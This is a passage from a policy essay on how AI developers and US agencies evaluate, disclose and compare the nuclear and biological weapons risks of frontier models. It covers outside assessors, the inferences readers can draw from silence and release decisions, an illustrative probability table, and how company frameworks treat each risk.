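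Such a panel would be slow. Its members would need clearances, and the government would have to check the report for secrets before publication. The Department of Homeland Security received the bioterrorism committee's draft for this check in January 2008, and the final report came out in September. The department used the check to dispute the committee's findings, although it also said it wanted the report published as quickly as possible. Members would also have a lifelong duty to protect what they had learned, which could make them cautious about discussing nuclear risk in public.

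The agency might also suppress the result. In 2019 the Navy refused a request to release a report by one of its advisory committees, calling it "pre-decisional", meaning part of a decision the Navy had yet to make. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) had to get a copy another way. Before starting work, a panel on AI would need a guarantee that the public would see at least its summary.

### Federally funded research centres

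The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research and development centres assess AI models for cyber risk. These are non-profit institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, that do long-term work for government sponsors. They already have secure buildings and cleared technical staff. Their agreements limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would choose the centres, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in roughly this way.

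The proposal would add expense, which the Federation considers manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Defense Department. The added time may be a bigger problem, since an outside assessor would have to finish within the 30 days that the June order allows for government review.

The centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose and pay the assessors. The assessors could catch technical errors but might be reluctant to tell their sponsor that its threshold was badly chosen.

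This design would be harder to apply to nuclear risk. The centres with the most relevant knowledge are Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which already work for NNSA. One laboratory could check another's evaluation of a model, and rivalry between them might make the check serious, but the public would still have to trust NNSA's account of the result. For biological risk, a centre could compare a developer's unpublished evidence with secret information about real attackers, which no private contractor can do. The developer would have to hand over that evidence and might not be allowed to see the full conclusions.

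### Public scores on secret questions

NNSA could also keep its questions secret and publish only the scores. This would be cheap, and Scale AI already does it with chemistry questions. If NNSA used the same questions each time, the public could see whether models were improving.

A score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. The Department of Homeland Security's relative figures ranked biological agents by risk without showing how large the risks were, and a score of 60% on undisclosed nuclear questions would have a similar problem. NNSA could help by publishing the average scores of physicists with no weapons experience and of experienced weapons designers. It might refuse, because even an average could reveal something sensitive if the test was short and people knew roughly what it covered.

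Publishing the scores could also help a weapon builder choose which model to use. Developers already run that risk when they publish virology scores, but they usually include a description of the safeguards. NNSA could reduce the danger by delaying publication until a developer had strengthened its safeguards, or by reporting only whether a model had passed a fixed level. However, a single pass or fail would hide gradual improvement, and outsiders still couldn't tell whether NNSA had set the level sensibly.

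For biological risk, it might be more useful for the government to share information with developers than the reverse. The Department of Homeland Security could give developers a summary of what people seeking biological weapons have tried and where they have failed, just as NNSA gave Anthropic its list of warning signs. Developers could then choose their tests with less guesswork. The summary would have to be vague enough to be harmless if it leaked, and a company that designed its tests around it would have no way to check whether the underlying intelligence was reliable.

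## How the two risks are compared

AI companies publish much more about biological risk than about nuclear risk, but the difference mostly reflects what they are able and willing to publish. It is therefore a poor guide to which risk AI increases more.

OpenAI has published nuclear and biological scores for the same models, but nobody can use them to compare the two risks. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, and nobody knows how much closer a correct answer brings someone to a weapon.

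### What silence tells a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could seriously help someone build a nuclear weapon. The developer releases the model and publishes no nuclear results. If the developer never publishes such results, whatever the evaluators find, their absence gives the reader no reason to change the 10% estimate.

Silence about a result is more worrying when a company decides case by case whether to publish. Suppose a company would publish 80% of reassuring results and 10% of alarming ones. If it publishes nothing, a reader who had put the chance of an alarming result at 10% should raise that estimate to 33%.

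Anthropic has a general practice of not publishing NNSA's results, so its silence is closer to the first case. OpenAI's silence is harder to interpret. It published nuclear scores in early 2025, removed nuclear risk from its tracked categories on 15 April, and released two new models the next day. The models' system card (OpenAI, 2025) gives results from four biological tests and no nuclear tests. The change applied to all later models, which suggests a general practice, but OpenAI had already seen the earlier scores when it made the change.

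A model's release is also some evidence that it is safe, but only if a bad finding could have stopped the release. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and developers release 20% of the dangerous models and 90% of the others, the public gets 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones. A released model then has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous (20 out of 830), down from 10% before release. If findings can't stop a release, developers release 90% of both kinds, and the chance stays at 10% (90 out of 900).

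The odds that a released model is dangerous equal the odds before its release, multiplied by the release rate for dangerous models and divided by the rate for safe ones. A reader who doesn't know whether findings can stop a release will reach an estimate between those for the two cases. If both cases seem equally likely, the average release rate for dangerous models is 55%, and the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 6.4%.

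For Anthropic's models, there are reasons to stay near the top of that range. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet before NNSA's pilot ended, so the pilot's final results can't have affected that decision. Anthropic also uses NNSA's findings to design safety measures, so after a bad finding it could have improved its nuclear classifier and released the model anyway. The release would then show that Anthropic trusted the classifier, but it would be little evidence of what the model knew.

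Readers have to guess much less about biological risk than about nuclear risk, because both companies publish biological conclusions they would presumably prefer not to have reached. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that its biological filters had not covered its human feedback platforms for eleven months. A company that admits such problems may still be hiding worse ones, but the absence of worse news is some evidence that it isn't.

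### The case from scarce materials

The usual argument for worrying more about biology starts from the scarcity of fissile material, not from test results. A model can explain physics but can't supply plutonium. Biological work needs supplies that are easier to get, and people who have them can still fail because they lack skill, so good advice can make more of a difference.

In its January update, the Frontier Model Forum says it believes that physical barriers and established security systems substantially reduce AI-related risks to nuclear materials and sites, and that biology and cybersecurity lack equivalent protection. It also finds it difficult to identify nuclear knowledge that someone could use to cause harm without getting past a site's defences, and suggests that comparable knowledge is easier to identify in biology or chemistry.

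Multiplying probabilities shows how much the scarcity could matter. Suppose a small group needs to obtain materials, learn what to do, and carry out the work, and that the chance of success at each step is independent of the others. The numbers below are invented.

| Weapon | Materials | Knowledge | Execution | Successes per 100,000 attempts | With knowledge doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
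| Biological | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 150 | 300 |

A model that doubles the chance that an attacker has enough knowledge doubles the number of successes for both kinds of weapon. But this adds two successes per 100,000 nuclear attempts and 150 per 100,000 biological attempts, which is 75 times as many. A model that supplied perfect knowledge would raise the nuclear figure only to 10, far below the biological starting figure of 150.

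The result depends heavily on the first column. The two totals would match only if the nuclear group had a 7.5% chance of getting material, 75 times the figure in the table. If governments and suppliers halved a group's chance of getting biological materials, from 0.3 to 0.15, they would exactly cancel the doubling of knowledge. In its April 2025 card, OpenAI expected its models to be able to help beginners soon. It encouraged stronger physical security for materials that could contribute to biological or chemical threats, because it expected the informational barriers to fall.

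### When the steps depend on each other

The multiplication assumes that AI changes only the knowledge column. But the Frontier Model Forum's workshops suggested that models might also help thieves get nuclear material. If a model doubled both the chance of getting material and the chance of having the knowledge, the nuclear figure would rise from 2 to 8 successes per 100,000 attempts. That increase of six is still far smaller than the 150 that the model adds in biology.

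A larger change is possible in theory. Nuclear sites rely on several independent layers of protection, and a thief must defeat all of them. If a thief has a one-in-four chance of defeating each of five layers, the chance of defeating all five is almost exactly the 0.001 in the table (0.25⁵). If a model raised the chance to one in two at every layer, the overall chance would be about 0.03, 32 times higher, and the nuclear total would be above 60. This is an extreme assumption, because a model can't do much about an armed guard or a thick wall. But a single skill, such as deceiving people, could help with several layers at once, and designers who treated the layers as independent would then have overestimated the protection.

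The steps also depend on each other, because a group that is good at one tends to be good at the others. A group that has stolen fissile material probably has money and discipline, and perhaps help from insiders. Its chance of having the knowledge might be 0.8 instead of 0.2, and its chance of carrying out the work 0.5 instead of 0.1. The nuclear total would then be 40 successes per 100,000 attempts. But such a group would need a model's help less, and perfect knowledge would add only 10 more successes. The same correction applies to biology, though probably less strongly, because getting the materials is a weaker sign of competence.

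Knowledge and execution are also hard to separate. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggests that doubling what people know on paper may lead to far less than double the successes. The same is likely true of weapon design, where much of the skill is tacit.

### States and small groups

For a government, the figure in the materials column can be much higher, because a country with its own reactors or enrichment plants may already have the material or be able to make it. Suppose such a country has the material, a 0.5 chance of having the knowledge, and a 0.5 chance of carrying out the work. It would succeed 25% of the time. If a model raised the knowledge figure to 0.6, the country would succeed 30% of the time. That is 5,000 more successes per 100,000 attempts, about 33 times the increase for a small biological group.

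There are few such countries, though, and many more possible small groups. A government can also train its own physicists, so a model might save it time without much changing its chance of eventual success. Even so, the fissile-material argument is mainly about terrorists and doesn't show that a model would be of little use to a state.

Governments may use models for biological weapons too. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks reviewed Anthropic's September report on misuse before publication. He called its findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. If he is right, evaluators can't divide the work by assuming that nuclear risk comes from states and biological risk from amateurs.

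### Differences in consequences

The table shows the number of successes but not how many people each would kill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a nuclear success kills 100,000 people and a biological one kills 1,000. The average nuclear attempt then causes two deaths and the average biological attempt 1.5, so nuclear attempts kill slightly more people on average even though they succeed far less often.

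The ranking changes again if a few biological attacks start a pandemic. If one in a hundred successful attacks kills a million people, the average biological attempt causes about 16 deaths, nearly all from that rare case. The argument for ranking biological risk first therefore depends on the worst outcomes as well as how easy the materials are to get.

Both companies emphasise those outcomes. OpenAI warns that a new threat as severe as the most dangerous biological agents could cause millions of deaths. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says it is concerned that novel chemical and biological weapons could cause damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and calls this threat inherently uncertain. Nobody knows how often a successful attack would become a pandemic, and changing that estimate by a factor of ten could determine which risk ranks higher.

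### How company frameworks treat the two risks

Anthropic and OpenAI both began by grouping nuclear risk with biological risk. An early test version of OpenAI's framework tracked all four kinds of CBRN threat as a single category, with a scale from low to critical. Anthropic's policy also set its weapons thresholds for CBRN as a whole. (Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of its first version, in September 2023.)

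In the post introducing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described the safeguards for its lower CBRN threshold as "primarily about" chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources, so they would have little to do with a state nuclear programme. The separate threshold for moderately resourced states dates from 31 March 2025, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

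The third version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 system card. The February Risk Report covers the policy's four categories of catastrophic risk: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. The policy therefore no longer had a nuclear threshold, which confirms what the later system cards suggest. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, with substantial uncertainty, but gave no rating for nuclear weapons.

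Readers can follow the biological ratings over time. In August, two of the four ratings worsened, though neither rose above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the second report. One of them, the rating for known chemical and biological weapons, worsened after Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters. A change of the same size in nuclear risk would not have affected any published rating.

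| Framework | Biological risk | Nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before 24 February 2026 | Shared CBRN thresholds | Shared CBRN thresholds |
| Anthropic, since then | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, with published ratings | Not among the four categories |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, since April 2025 | Tracked, with two thresholds | Studied, with no commitment to measure it for each major release |
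| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Named in both upper tiers | Part of the CBRN category but not mentioned in the tiers |

OpenAI also attaches different consequences to the two kinds of finding. It commits not to release a model that reaches the High level in biology until sufficient safeguards are in place. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI commits to stop developing it until the company has worked out which safeguards would be enough. For a nuclear finding, OpenAI lists only a "potential response" and doesn't promise to hold the model back. Outsiders can therefore learn something about a model's biological ability from its release, but much less about its nuclear ability.

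The 2026 governance framework is less consistent. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of CBRN harm, and it sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than in the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A radiological device could plausibly pass that threshold by contaminating part of a city, and building one requires no fissile material. Yet neither upper tier describes radiological ability.

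### Judged risk or ease of measurement

In a post on biological risk, Anthropic explains that it made biological weapons a major initial focus because of the possible consequences. This judgement about risk is reasonable, given the possibility of a pandemic.

OpenAI's reasons for giving nuclear risk less attention are more mixed. One is the physical barriers, which affect the danger itself, and the other is the need for classified information, which affects what the company can measure. OpenAI also mentions the higher potential severity of biological threats, but in the Preparedness Framework this is relative to chemical threats. It compares the severity of nuclear risk with that of radiological risk and finds nuclear risk substantially worse. It does not rank biological threats above nuclear ones in either comparison.

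Some outsiders also accept the argument about physical barriers, and others consider biology the greater threat. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary that criticises other parts of the framework, accepts the demotion of nuclear risk because it rates biology as by far the biggest of the four risks. So the ranking isn't just a convenient excuse for AI companies, although the commentator had no more access to nuclear results than other outsiders.

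The companies' response to uncertainty is better evidence that measurement matters. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites an industry report that several other developers have restricted their models because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make chemical or biological weapons. Uncertainty leads to more caution in biology, but it has nearly the opposite effect for nuclear weapons, where OpenAI gives its inability to study the subject fully as one of its reasons for not tracking it.

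Developers became cautious about biology only after their models had done well on the available tests, which left them in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". It is fair to say that a company could hardly release anything if it took the same precautions against every danger it had never measured. But OpenAI had measured part of nuclear risk, and its best system had done well, which is closer to the early stage of the biology case than to having no evidence.

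Difficulty of measurement explains Anthropic's choice less well, because Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from its thresholds even though NNSA was evaluating its models. The company may have judged the risk low. It may also have wanted to be able to defend its policy's conclusions in public. The new Risk Reports set out evidence for each rating, and outside experts must sometimes review them, but a nuclear rating would rest on evidence that Anthropic itself can't fully see.

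However, a company doesn't need classified information to write a nuclear threshold. Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold described how much help for a state programme would be too much without mentioning any weapon secret. NNSA could have told Anthropic whether a model had crossed such a threshold, and Anthropic could have committed in advance to withholding any model that had. The public would still not have seen the results, but they could have inferred from each release that NNSA had not found the model to be over the threshold.
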